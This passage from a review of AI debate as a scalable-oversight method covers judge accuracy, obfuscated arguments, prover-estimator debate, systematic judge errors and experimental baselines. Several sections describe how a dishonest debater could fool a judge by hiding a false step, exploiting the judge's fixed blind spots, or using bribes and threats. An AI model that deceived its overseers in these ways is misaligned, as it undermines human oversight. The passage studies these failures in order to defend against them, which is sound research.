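The other favourable kind of question has independent pieces of evidence, like the pros and cons of a car. Each side shows its strongest points first, the weights of those points add up, and the order of speaking no longer matters. The error comes from evidence the debaters had no time to show. Kovařík and Carey bound this error by assuming that every unseen fact is as strong as the last ones shown. That works if few facts remain, but when many do, the answer can still be badly wrong.

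Suppose a judge has to say whether a crate of 100 lamps came from a good factory, where 2% of lamps are faulty, or a bad one, where 10% are. Three-quarters of crates come from the good factory, so an unaided judge says "good" every time and is right 75% of the time. Alice and Bob have tested all the lamps, and each may show the judge one. Alice, arguing for the good factory, shows a working lamp. Bob, arguing for the bad factory, shows a faulty lamp if the crate contains one, as 87% of good crates do.

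A judge who treats these two lamps as random picks believes the good factory is only 40% likely and decides against it. The judge makes this error with most of the good crates, so accuracy falls from 75% to about 35%. The debaters have opposite interests, both lamps are genuine, and the judge knows the fault rates. The judge's only mistake is to ignore that Bob went looking for a faulty lamp.

Kovařík and Carey's judge makes the same mistake. They note that it updates on each fact as though nobody had selected it strategically. This assumption simplifies the mathematics and may describe some real judges, but it also means that the paper's hard questions are hard for this particular kind of judge.

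A judge who knows how Bob chooses learns only that the crate has at least one faulty lamp. That is almost as likely for a good crate as for a bad one, so the probability that the crate came from the good factory falls only slightly, from 75% to 72%. The judge still says "good" and is right 75% of the time. If each debater could show five lamps, Bob could find five faulty ones in 98% of bad crates but only 5% of good ones, so a judge who says "bad" only when Bob shows five faulty lamps would be right 96% of the time.

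The same reasoning helps the judge in the example with three facts. Bob has two turns and would reveal a false fact if there were one, so if he talks about something else, all three facts must be true.

### Why an ideal judge cannot lose on average

An ideal judge, who allows for selection, never loses accuracy on average by listening to a debate. The argument comes from decision theory. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a rational person never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before making a choice. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof, which turns on one inequality:

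Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k).

For a judge, j is an answer, k is a possible transcript of the debate, and f(j, k) is the probability that the debate produces transcript k and answer j is correct. The left side is the probability that the judge is right when it picks the best answer for each transcript. The right side is the highest probability of being right if the judge must give the same answer after every transcript, as an unaided judge does. The left side cannot be smaller because the judge could give the unaided answer after every transcript. It is larger if some transcript makes another answer strictly better than the unaided one.

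The proof holds even if the debaters are unskilled, omit facts, mislead or stall, as long as the judge knows how likely each transcript would be if each answer were true. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) builds this requirement into its model of a judge, who starts with the evidence available before the debate and has a probability for each debater's message under each possible true answer. In practice this is a lot to know, especially about debaters more capable than the judge.

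The judge's probabilities also have to be right. Good's theorem is about what people expect based on their own beliefs, and someone with mistaken beliefs may expect to gain but lose. Torsell shows that the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had already dealt with the more useful case in 1931, that of repeated bets in which the bettor's probabilities equal the real frequencies of the events. More evidence then never reduces the bettor's actual winnings, which are closer to what an experimenter measures as accuracy.

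Graves (1989) shows in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* that the theorem still holds when the evidence is uncertain, as when a judge is not sure that a debater has established a point. Bradley and Steele argue in *Can free evidence be bad?* that it does not generally hold for someone whose beliefs are too vague for exact probabilities. Many human judges may have beliefs this vague.

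The theorem also applies only to the quantity that the judge is trying to maximise. On questions with graded answers, that quantity can improve while debate error gets worse. For example, a judge might face ten equally likely worlds, where the true answer is 0 in one, 1 in another and 1/2 in the other eight. If the judge reports the average, 1/2, the report is off by 0.1 on average. Evidence then reveals which half of the worlds contains the real one. One half has the 0 and four of the worlds at 1/2, and the other has the 1 and the remaining four. The judge now reports 0.4 or 0.6, and the average distance from the truth rises to 0.16. The average squared distance, which is the measure that reporting the average minimises, falls from 0.05 to 0.04. So even a judge with perfect beliefs can do worse on Kovařík and Carey's measure after getting more information, although this cannot happen on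 yes-or-no questions.

An average guarantee also doesn't protect the judge in a particular case. In the version with five lamps each, the ideal judge's accuracy rises from 75% to 96%, but about 4% of all crates are good ones that contain at least five faulty lamps. The debate makes the ideal judge wrong about these crates, which the unaided judge would have got right. Real judges can also lose accuracy on average, as in earlier experiments that Carro and colleagues cite, so at least some of them fall short of the ideal.

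### When competition can replace a sophisticated judge

Economists studied a similar problem long before AI debate, with sellers, lobbyists or litigants in place of the debaters. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked whether competition between parties who provide verifiable information brings out everything relevant. They found that a single party may be enough if the decision-maker is strategically sophisticated and knows both the relevant variables and what the parties want, because such a decision-maker treats anything left out as a bad sign. If the decision-maker is naive or poorly informed, even competition is not generally sufficient.

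The exception is when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Competition can then reduce or even eliminate the listener's need for sophistication and prior knowledge. Debate seems to meet this condition, because one debater wins only if the other loses. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, summarise the central result, which is that full disclosure is the only equilibrium if, for every possible state of the world, some party wants that state known.

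The naive judge of feature debate still fails on the examples with three facts, because the honest debater wants the truth known but has too few turns to show it. Kovařík and Carey's result for N facts agrees with Milgrom and Roberts when there are enough turns: the honest debater reveals everything relevant, and even a judge who never thinks about motives reaches the right answer. Opposed interests can therefore make up for a naive judge, but only if the debate is long enough to present the whole case. Outside debate, where interests are less directly opposed, competition may give naive people little protection. Ispano and Schwardmann (2016), in *Competitive pricing and quality disclosure to cursed consumers*, find that sellers can exploit naive customers even in a competitive market that also has sophisticated ones.

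What each party can reveal also matters. Gentzkow and Kamenica give an example of two drug companies, each deciding whether to disclose how well its own drug works. Half the customers always buy whichever drug looks better, and half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work well for them. If both companies disclose, each sells to 34% of the customers, and if neither does, each sells to 25%. But a company that discloses alone sells to 20% while its rival sells to 40%, so neither discloses, and customers learn nothing. If the two companies colluded to maximise their joint sales, customers would learn more.

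If each company can also publish the facts about its rival's drug, each wants to do so, and full disclosure becomes an equilibrium. The general condition is that each party must be able to bring about, on its own, any possible outcome that is more informative. Debate partly satisfies this condition because each side can attack the other's answer, but the debate about odd and even numbers does not, because neither debater has enough turns to reveal all three facts.

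Gentzkow and Kamenica assume a listener who can process any amount of information without effort. With such a listener, the worst a party can do is reveal nothing, and nobody can obscure a rival's information with useless messages. But a person reading a long debate has limited time and attention, so a debater with a weak case may gain by making the argument longer.

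## Long flawed arguments and fallible judges

The 2018 theorem assumes optimal play and a judge who never errs on the last step, and the two main objections to exact correctness are that these assumptions can fail. Finding a false step can be far harder than writing the argument that contains it, so a long argument can defeat an honest opponent as well as a tired judge. A judge may also make the same mistake every time.

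### Knowing that an argument is wrong but not where

Barnes and Christiano described the first problem in 2020, after running debates at OpenAI in which people argued about physics questions. Under the rules used there at the end of 2019, a disagreement about a sub-claim started a shorter debate on that sub-claim alone, and its result decided the whole debate. A dishonest debater could therefore win with an obfuscated argument if the honest debater failed to identify the false step. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, note that such arguments emerged naturally in the OpenAI debates, and take this as a sign that debaters may drift towards them in some settings.

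Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with an argument of 1,000 steps. The conclusion depends on every step, but exactly one is false, and it looks as plausible as the rest. Bob may challenge one step, which the judge then checks. If Bob can't tell which step is false, he has to pick at random, so he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing the flaw. He would need about 3,000 debates for a 95% chance of exposing it at least once.

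Bob may still be certain that the conclusion is false, because he can test it another way. For example, suppose Alice claims that 8,051 is prime. If it were, dividing 2⁸⁰⁵⁰ by 8,051 would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is 2,274, so 8,051 isn't prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal its factors. Bob can soon find them, 83 and 97, because the number is small. But nobody knows a fast way to factor the product of two random primes with hundreds of digits each, and RSA encryption relies on that. Alice can argue that such a product is prime by dividing the range of possible factors into intervals and claiming, for each interval, that it contains no factor. Both debaters know that one of these claims is false, but neither can find out which.

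Bob can tell the judge that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest Bob would say the same about a sound argument. In 999 debates out of 1,000, the judge sees Bob challenge a step that holds, whether the argument is flawed or sound. Bob can get around this if the judge can check his separate reason for thinking the result is wrong, as with the remainder. An expert who relies on a trained sense that a result must be wrong can't give the judge anything similar to check.

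Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by requiring Alice to write out her whole argument, but this gives up the main advantage of focusing on one small part.

### Estimating instead of searching

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a protocol called prover-estimator debate. Bob, the estimator, now estimates how likely each part of the argument is to be true, rather than having to find the false step. Alice, the prover, has to show that his estimates are wrong.

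1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes. A random draw with that probability gives a yes or a no. Alice earns a small reward if it matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into a few sub-claims that together settle it.
3. Bob assigns a probability to each combination of true and false sub-claims, and so to each sub-claim.
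4. A draw from these new probabilities shows what they imply for the original claim. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier figure in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
5. Alice picks one sub-claim, and the debaters repeat steps 2 to 4 on it.
6. When a claim is small enough, a person judges it. Alice gains or loses the difference between that judgement and Bob's probability.

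Alice and Bob play a zero-sum game. The stakes rise each round, so a debater who gains from a lie early loses more when it is exposed later.

Suppose the 1,000-step argument has ten parts, each with ten sections of ten steps. Bob knows that the conclusion is false and gives it a probability of 0. Alice has claimed that it is true, so she earns nothing from the opening draw. Bob then says that exactly one part is false and that all ten are equally likely to be the false one, so he gives each part a 90% probability of being true. He gives 99% to each section of the part Alice picks, and 99.9% to each step of the section she picks next. These probabilities are consistent, so step 4 earns her nothing on average. If she says at the end that 99.9% is too low, she gains 0.001 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the other, which averages to zero. She would have collected the opening reward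 if she had admitted that the conclusion was false.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare Bob to a code reviewer. Finding a bug by reading code is hard, but a reviewer can often tell where bugs are likely and ask for tests there.

### Why the argument must be stable

A dishonest Bob can use the same tactic against a sound argument. He gives a true conclusion a probability of 0 and spreads his doubt across the 1,000 steps, giving each a probability of 99.9%. Alice, who has told the truth, earns only 0.001 when the last step turns out to be true. If the stakes rise fourfold each round, an honest Bob would have lost 1/256, or about 0.004, so he does better by lying. Alice would even do better by giving the wrong answer, since she would then earn the 1/256 from the opening draw.

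The theorem excludes such cases with a condition called ρ-stability. It requires that if each sub-claim's probability is off by at most ε, the conclusion's probability is off by at most ρ × ε. For a claim that depends on all ten of its sub-claims being true, ρ is 10, because errors of 0.1 in their probabilities can add up to an error of 1 in the claim's probability.

ρ can be much smaller for a claim about the balance of evidence. Suppose the claim is that most of 60 studies support a drug, and 40 of them do. Ten of the 40 would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so Bob would need to cast an average doubt of at least 1/4 on the supporting studies. Alice can expose a doubt that large, so ρ is 4.

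A protocol set for ρ = 4 gives no guarantee to an honest Alice whose only argument is a chain of ten essential steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish true arguments of that kind from false ones, and rejecting both is safer. Setting ρ to 10 would cover the chain, but with three levels an honest Alice would then earn only 1/10,000, an even weaker signal than Bob's one-in-a-thousand chance of guessing the false step. For mathematics, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest asking the debaters for proofs that a computer can verify, and reserving prover-estimator debate for less precise evidence.

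### A margin on average

The theorem shows that if Alice can answer every sub-claim and her argument is stable, telling the truth gives her an average reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ whatever Bob does, where d is the number of levels. It also shows that if she answers some questions wrongly, a Bob with more computing power can reduce her average reward roughly in proportion to her errors.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues then consider an equilibrium in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob responds to it (a Stackelberg equilibrium). There, the share of questions that Alice answers correctly is more than

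1 − 5ε,

provided that unanswerable sub-claims and unstable arguments each turn up on no more than ε/ρᵈ⁺¹ of the questions. Here ε is the error rate that the trainer will accept, not the error in Bob's estimates. For 95% accuracy, ε is 1%. With ρ = 4 and three levels, each kind of exception may then affect at most one question in 25,600.

The guarantee therefore holds only on average and within a margin. On yes-or-no questions, it keeps the average debate error below 5ε. It covers Alice's answers after successful training, not the judge's ability to pick the right side in a particular debate.

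Bob's task may also require too much computation in practice. The bound on his computation contains the factor 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of sub-claims at each level, and for ten sub-claims that is about a billion. The precision needed in the example multiplies the bound by another 655 million. These are upper limits, and a real estimator might need far less. But the proof establishes only that a suitable Bob exists, and it constructs him with a procedure that nobody could run, because each step requires the true answers. We don't know whether ordinary training would find him.

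Chen, Li and Xun found an error in the main theorem of the first version, whose definition of stability didn't support the proof. They are co-authors of the July 2026 revision, which contains the corrected definition used here.

### A guarantee for every question

Li and colleagues, including Brown-Cohen, have also designed a simpler protocol for the same stable arguments. Alice says which of her sub-claims are true. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to mistakes in them, and she loses at once if the figure is above ρ. Otherwise he picks a sub-claim at random to continue with, weighting his choice so that he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one whenever her conclusion is false. He can do this without knowing which sub-claims are true.

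Suppose Alice says that 40 of 60 studies support her claim, but at most half do. At least ten of the 40 must then be false, so a random pick among them finds a false one at least a quarter of the time. If the argument has three such levels, Bob catches her in at least one debate out of 64 on average, and about 190 debates give him a 95% chance of catching her at least once. The full argument could have 216,000 endpoints, far more than the 1,000 steps of the chain that took 3,000 debates. An honest Alice with a stable argument never loses, so a single loss is enough to reject her answer.

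This holds for each question separately, and running more debates can make the chance of error arbitrarily small. For stable arguments, it comes much closer to exact correctness than prover-estimator debate. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, which Li and colleagues expect to make training more stable.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if its only information about human judgement comes from people's answers. For the 1,000-step argument, whatever the rules of debate, Bob and the judge together would need at least 900 human answers to be right 95% of the time, assuming that each step poses a different question. A protocol might need fewer if it could use knowledge of how human judgement works internally, but they doubt that the known methods for doing this with computer programs would carry over to people.

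### When the judge makes the same mistake every time

All these theorems take the human answers as given. In the prime-counting debate, suppose the question is how many primes there are up to 128, and the judge can test any number correctly except 91, which they firmly believe is prime even though it is 7 × 13. The true count is 31, but Alice says 32 and, at every split, puts the extra prime in the half that contains 91. Bob correctly names that half each time. After seven rounds they reach 91, the judge declares it prime, and Alice wins.

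She would have lost by telling the truth. If she says 31, Bob can steer the debate to 91, where she has to deny what the judge believes. So optimal play leads to 32, even though the judge is right about 127 of the 128 numbers. Holding more debates or a longer one wouldn't help, because the judge would make the same mistake each time.

The danger grows with the number of places where a debater can put a false claim. Suppose a judge consistently gets the same one in 1,000 claims wrong, and those claims are scattered at random. An argument with ten possible endpoints has a 99% chance of containing none of those claims, but one with 1,000 endpoints has only a 37% chance. In both cases, the judge would score 99.9% on a test of random claims.

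Kovařík and Carey warned in 2019 that debaters might find a "bug" in the human judge. They also mention bribes and threats, which work if the judge believes them, even if the debater could never follow through. They thought further research was needed on how badly debate fails as the judge departs from the ideal.

Reviews of wrong verdicts suggest that either the judge or the debaters can be at fault. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) examines 12 debates on logic problems in which an AI judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, picked the wrong side. The judge's faulty logic caused 11 of these errors, and the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) traces most of the human judges' errors in debate to the debater with the correct answer, who usually chose poor quotations. In *Debate Helps Supervise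 Unreliable Experts* (2023), 29% of the wrong verdicts in debates between people involved a dishonest debater playing to the judge's false intuition, and in 46% the honest debater could have used the evidence better. More skilled debaters should make fewer mistakes when arguing for the correct answer, but they may also be better at exploiting the judge's mistakes when arguing for the wrong one.

### Juries with different blind spots

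Voudouris, Witte and Akata analyse this problem in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). Carro and colleagues summarise the paper as showing that systematic errors can let a dishonest debater win, and as calling for solutions. Voudouris and colleagues consider it crucial that judges be reliable in the worst case, on any claim a debater could steer them to, not only on an average claim. They propose juries whose members differ from one another.

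A jury is harder to fool when its members have different blind spots. Suppose an argument has 1,000 possible endpoints, and each juror is reliably wrong about 10% of them. A dishonest debater facing one juror can then place a false claim at any of about 100 endpoints without being caught. If the jurors' blind spots are independent, a majority of five is wrong about nine endpoints on average. With fifteen jurors the average falls to 0.03, so most likely the debater has no such endpoint to use. But if all fifteen have the same blind spots, the debater still has about 100.

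Real jurors fall between these extremes, because people who share a language and an education also share misconceptions. Voudouris and colleagues expect that voting won't remove shared biases, and Carro and colleagues saw this in panels made up of copies of one AI model. Researchers also haven't settled how much weight to give a confident juror, whether jurors should deliberate, or how to combine people with AI systems.

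Irving had discussed the same weakness in 2025, in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, and has also suggested using several judges. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite that essay in proposing further work on protocols that reduce systematic human error. Prover-estimator debate does not correct such errors, though stable arguments may limit the damage. If an honest Alice foresees that the judge will wrongly reject two of the 40 studies that support a drug, she can concede those two and still have a majority. If her argument were a chain in which every step is essential, one such mistake would defeat her.

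The forum post *Can we trust the judge* proposes measuring judges' errors first. It suggests building known human biases into the debaters' adversarial training and modeling judges with signal detection theory, a method from psychology that separately measures how well someone tells true claims from false ones and how readily they say "true". Two equally accurate judges can differ in how readily they say "true", and a debater would exploit them in different ways.

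### What the objections mean for accuracy gain

Debate cannot reliably reach the correct answer on questions where obfuscated arguments work, but it can still raise accuracy on others. On those where they work, debate has almost no effect on the accuracy of a judge who understands the problem. Suppose such a judge thinks a 1,000-step argument is equally likely to be sound or to have one flaw. If one randomly chosen step is checked and found sound, the probability that the whole argument is sound rises from 50% to 50.025%. A judge who takes that check as proof will accept nearly every argument, flawed or not. If half the arguments are flawed, that judge will be right about half the time, even if they would have been right 70% of the time unaided.

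Systematic error can make the gain negative even for a judge who reasons carefully. The theorem that free evidence never hurts on average requires correct probabilities, and a judge who is sure that 91 is prime doesn't have them. The effect then depends on what the judge believed before the debate. If the debate concludes that there are 32 primes up to 128, one too many, a judge who had no idea of the number is better off, but one who remembered the correct figure of 31 from a table and was persuaded to change it is worse off.

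## More accurate than what? Choosing the baseline and the score

An accuracy gain is the judge's accuracy after debate minus a baseline accuracy, so its size depends on the baseline. Researchers have used five main baselines. The table assumes that each question has two candidate answers, one of them correct, as in most of the experiments.

| Baseline | What the judge has | What a gain over it measures |
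|---|---|---|
| Chance | Nothing, since a coin picks the answer | Everything the judge knows, from the debate or from before |
| Direct question answering | The question and the candidate answers | What the debate adds to the judge's own knowledge |
| Stated prior belief | The same, and the judge gives a probability before the debate | How far the debate moves this judge on this question |
| Consultancy with an assigned side | One adviser, told at random to defend the right or the wrong answer | What an opponent adds to an adviser whose side means nothing |
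| Consultancy with a chosen side | One adviser, who defends the answer it prefers | What an opponent adds to an adviser who may usually be right |

Only direct question answering and the stated prior belief describe an unaided judge. If a judge gets 75% right with or without a debate, and chance is 50%, debate shows a gain of 25 points over chance but none over direct question answering. In consultancy, the judge has help from someone who may be misleading them, and can end up less accurate than with no help. Judges can therefore be more accurate with debate than with consultancy without being more accurate than an unaided judge.

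### Judges who could read the story

Early experiments with written arguments found no gain in judges' accuracy. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) took its questions from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, most of them science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Fourteen experienced writers read the stories and argued for either the right answer or a wrong one, in at most 500 characters plus up to three quotations. The judges were 194 crowdworkers who had not read the story but could look through it for 90 seconds.

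Some judges got only the story, some also got both writers' quotations, and some got the story, the quotations and the arguments. About half of the questions had a wrong answer that had fooled hurried readers and that careful readers had found the most tempting. On those questions, accuracy was 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with the quotations added, and 71.7% with the arguments added as well. Accuracy with both quotations and arguments was therefore 3.7 points higher than with the story alone, but 1.6 points lower than with the story and quotations. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the remaining questions. Parrish and colleagues concluded that the quotations helped and the arguments had no clear effect.

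The writers in that experiment worked separately, so neither had to answer the other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of rebuttals, kept the better half of a pool of 32 judges, and allowed five minutes for each decision. Judges chose the right answer 74.8% of the time with the story and the quotations but no arguments, 72.8% after reading the opening arguments, and 72.2% after the rebuttals. None of these differences was statistically significant.

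These judges could look for the answer themselves, so the arguments had less to add. In a survey after the single-turn experiment, 21 of 91 crowdworkers also said they had ignored the arguments from the start or given up on them as too misleading. The results show that short debates add little for someone who already has the source and the relevant quotations, but not whether they would help a judge who has no other way to find the answer.

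### Judges who could not

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, by Michael, Mahdi and colleagues at New York University, also used QuALITY questions but let only the debaters read the story, a design called hidden information. The 19 participants, 12 of them from the university's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. A debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 of verified quotation. The judge could ask questions and decided when to end the debate.

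In consultancy, one adviser defended an answer assigned by coin toss, with twice the space per turn so that the judge got as much text as in a debate. Judges were right in 84% of the 154 human debates and 74% of the 96 human consultancies. The difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and it holds after correcting for which judges took part. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, and the difference was not significant.

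The experiment had no condition in which judges answered the questions unaided, but each judge gave a probability for each answer before the debate began. That probability was between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates, and between 35% and 65% in 97%. The judges therefore felt they were guessing. This makes 50% the natural baseline and the gain 34 points.

However, a stated prior measures a judge's confidence, and a judge who reports 52% every time could still be right more often. The wording of a question can make one answer seem more likely even to someone who knows nothing about the story. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, by Khan, Hughes and colleagues, measured this accuracy directly. Human judges given only a QuALITY question and two answers were right 60% of the time. If the New York judges would have done as well with the same information, their gain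 was 24 points.

Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters and advisers. For their main comparison, the system wrote 16 drafts of each argument and kept the one that a separate scoring model rated most persuasive. Debates and consultancies both had three rounds and a limit of 900 words in total, and a tool marked which quotations came from the story. Language models and 21 people served as judges.

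| Judges | Question and answers only | Consultancy, assigned side | Debate | Full story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% |

Debate raised accuracy by 28 points over unaided judgment for both language models and people. Compared with consultancy, it raised accuracy by 22 points for the language models but only 10 for the people. The difference arises from consultancy itself, which raised the people's accuracy by 18 points and the language models' by only 6, perhaps because the people were less easily misled by a lone adviser. Using consultancy as the only baseline would therefore make debate appear to help language models more than twice as much as people.

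### The share of the gap closed

A gain of 28 points means more if only 30 were available. Khan and colleagues therefore also report the "performance gap recovered", which compares the gain with the largest one possible:

share of gap closed = (accuracy after debate − unaided accuracy) ÷ (ceiling − unaided accuracy).

Khan and colleagues use the accuracy of the same kind of judge with the full story as the ceiling. On the table's figures, debate closes about 63% of the gap for the language models. The researchers didn't test people with the full story, but they expected them to score at least 89%, because earlier readers had reached that on QuALITY's hard questions and their own selection was easier. For human judges, debate closes 97% of the gap if the ceiling is 89% and 70% if it is 100%, so the true share probably lies in between.

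The ceiling makes a similar difference in Michael and colleagues' experiment. If the judges started at 50% and could have reached 100%, debate closed

(84 − 50) ÷ (100 − 50) = 68%

of the gap. But some of the answers in the key, which the experimenters treat as true when they score a judge, were doubtful. After each debate, the debaters rated whether the official answer was really correct. They called it a toss-up 10% of the time and thought it probably or definitely wrong 3% of the time. Michael and colleagues counted each toss-up as half right and estimated a ceiling of about 92.5% (the rounded percentages give 92%). On that basis, debate closed

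(84 − 50) ÷ (92.5 − 50) = 80%

of the gap, with exactly the same verdicts.

The estimated ceiling of 92.5% may be too low. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that a good judge can often tell which answer the question's author had in mind, even if the story doesn't support it. Their review of the wrong verdicts also suggests a higher ceiling. If judges could do no better than 92.5%, faulty questions should have led to wrong verdicts in 11 or 12 of the 154 debates. The reviewers blamed a bad question for only 13% of the wrong verdicts, or about three debates, although ambiguity may have contributed to others. Debate therefore probably closed between 68% and 80% of the gap, or less if the judges could have done better than 50% unaided.

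### Weaker judges with the same information

A debate can easily help a judge who hasn't read the story, because the judge learns something from almost any genuine quotation, even if the debaters are no better at reasoning. But the gap between people and more capable AI systems will probably include reasoning and general knowledge as well as access to documents.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, tested both kinds of gap, using 128 questions sampled from each of nine sets. In three sets, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. In the other six, which covered mathematics, logic, science, general knowledge and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were that model and three weaker ones. The table compares debate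 with direct question answering on the text-only questions.

| Judge | Article hidden from the judge | Nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | No better | Debate worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Debate better | Debate better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Debate better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, same as the debaters | Debate better | Debate worse |

When nothing was hidden from the judges, only one of the four did better with debate, and its p-value of 0.037 is weak evidence because it was one of several comparisons. Debate made no significant difference on the questions with images, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge. Even on questions about an article that was hidden from the judges during debate, judges did best when they could read the article themselves. Kenton and colleagues wrote that strong evidence for debate would be a clear advantage over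 direct question answering and, ideally, accuracy as high as with the article. They reported that they had found neither a clear advantage nor accuracy that high.

They suggest that the judges' training may be partly responsible. Developers train and test language models on answering questions directly, so judging a debate is a less familiar task. If they are right, a judge trained on debates might show a larger gain. Later studies, including one by Elasky and colleagues in 2026, have examined when a gain appears.

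It is also unclear how much of the gain on hidden texts comes from arguing. When Khan and colleagues gave a language-model judge only the debaters' quotations, it was much more accurate than when it also saw their arguments. The judge was least accurate with arguments alone, because a debater with the wrong answer could more easily make things up. Parrish and colleagues' judges also did best with quotations alone. Khan's debaters still chose their quotations competitively, so an opponent may be useful mainly for bringing out evidence that the other side would omit.

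The debates between people suggest that arguments can matter as well. Judges were more accurate after these debates than after the consultancies, even though the debates revealed less of the story on average (3.5%, against 5.8%). Michael and colleagues think a claim becomes more credible when an opponent has had the chance to refute it and hasn't. A consultant's claims can't gain credibility this way, so the consultant has to quote more.

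If rebuttals contributed much to judges' accuracy, longer debates should help more. So far they haven't for language-model judges. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three. Khan and colleagues got their best results from these judges after one or two rounds, and the weaker judges became less accurate as debates went on.

### An adviser who has to lie half the time

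Debate beat consultancy in most of these comparisons, including many where it did not beat direct question answering. Kenton and colleagues consider consultancy a weak baseline, because the adviser has to argue for the wrong answer half of the time. Always believing the adviser makes a judge right 50% of the time, while ignoring the adviser leaves the judge as accurate as an unaided one. Believing the adviser too often can put the judge's accuracy anywhere in between. On the questions with images, consultancy was significantly worse than direct question answering, so a method could beat consultancy just by lowering the judge's accuracy less.

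The size of debate's advantage also depends on how many advisers the judge hears. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compares debate with several forms of consultancy, including double consultancy, in which each answer has its own adviser.

| Questions | Single consultancy | Double consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 73.5% | 82.2% | 82.5% |
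| Hard | 56.7% | 62.0% | 65.7% |

Debate beats single consultancy by 9.0 points on both hard and easy questions. It beats double consultancy by 3.7 points on the hard questions and only 0.3 on the easy ones. Most of debate's advantage over single consultancy therefore comes from the judge hearing a case for each answer.

Michael and colleagues defend assigning the adviser a side as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training AI assistants. This training rewards answers that merely look right if people can't tell them from correct ones. Nobody tells the model to lie, and its lies may be rare and hard to spot. Consultancy makes the problem visible by having the adviser defend a false answer half of the time.

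In a forum discussion of the baseline, a researcher who had run such experiments gave another reason for assigning the adviser's side at random. If an AI adviser chooses its own side and is right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by always agreeing, without supervising the adviser. If a coin flip decides the side, the judge learns nothing from which side the adviser argues, so any accuracy above 50% has to come from the judge's own knowledge or from what the adviser says. This makes it easier to measure how much information each method gives the judge. The researcher added that he wouldn't want to use an adviser with a randomly assigned side to answer real questions.

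That last point is the main objection in Roger's *Open consultancy* (2024). Someone who wants reliable answers from an untrusted AI system should compare debate with the best simple alternative, which Roger argues is to let the system choose which answer to defend. Training rewards the system for convincing a judge who knows less. If true answers are easier to argue for, it gets more reward by choosing them, even if it is inclined to deceive. After training, its choice is the final answer, and nobody needs to judge the argument.

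Roger also argues that this method can do better than debate if judges are erratic. Suppose a judge scores the case for a true answer at 55 out of 100 on average and the case for a false one at 50, but each score varies randomly with a standard deviation of 30. In a single debate, the outcome is mostly random, and the true answer wins only about 55% of the time. A system trained on thousands of such scores would learn that true answers score higher on average and would always choose them. The example assumes that the system cannot predict the random part and that judges are no more discerning when they see the two cases side by side.

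Akbir Khan, the first author of the study with persuasive debaters, rejects the second assumption. He says he could argue plausibly that the square root of 3 is rational or that it is irrational, and a judge who saw only one of these arguments might accept it. In a debate, the judge has to compare them and can pick only one. If a judge finds some falsehood more convincing than the truth, a system trained to convince will argue for the falsehood every time, whereas an adviser with an assigned side will at least defend the truth half the time.

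Part of the dispute comes from comparing a trained method with an untrained one. The researcher who defended the assigned side pointed out that a system trained by debate can also learn to choose the answer most likely to win, as Irving and colleagues originally planned. The fair comparison is then between two systems that choose their answers, one trained by debate and one by consultancy.

Kenton and colleagues made a partial comparison by sorting their existing results. They kept only the consultancies in which the adviser was assigned the answer it would have given itself. For debates, they treated the debater assigned the model's own answer as the one that had chosen its side. The model's own answer was correct on 88% of the questions with a hidden article, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of the questions with images.

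Judges agreed with the adviser in consultancy at least as often as with the corresponding debater in debate, and usually more often. They were slightly more accurate in consultancy when the model was right, but much more accurate in debate when it was wrong. On questions with a hidden article, the model was usually right, so consultancy was more accurate overall when the adviser chose which side to argue. Debate was more accurate on those questions when the adviser's side was assigned at random.

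These results also show that random assignment isn't quite the worst case, because judges were more likely to accept a wrong answer if the adviser would have chosen it anyway than if the coin had assigned it. Kenton and colleagues think this is because the adviser tends to be wrong on harder questions, where the judge is less able to notice the error. In a forum discussion of *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Roger pointed out that the experiment doesn't test his proposal, since nobody had trained the adviser to convince the judge and the judge still made the final decision.

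### Accuracy, probabilities and macro-F1

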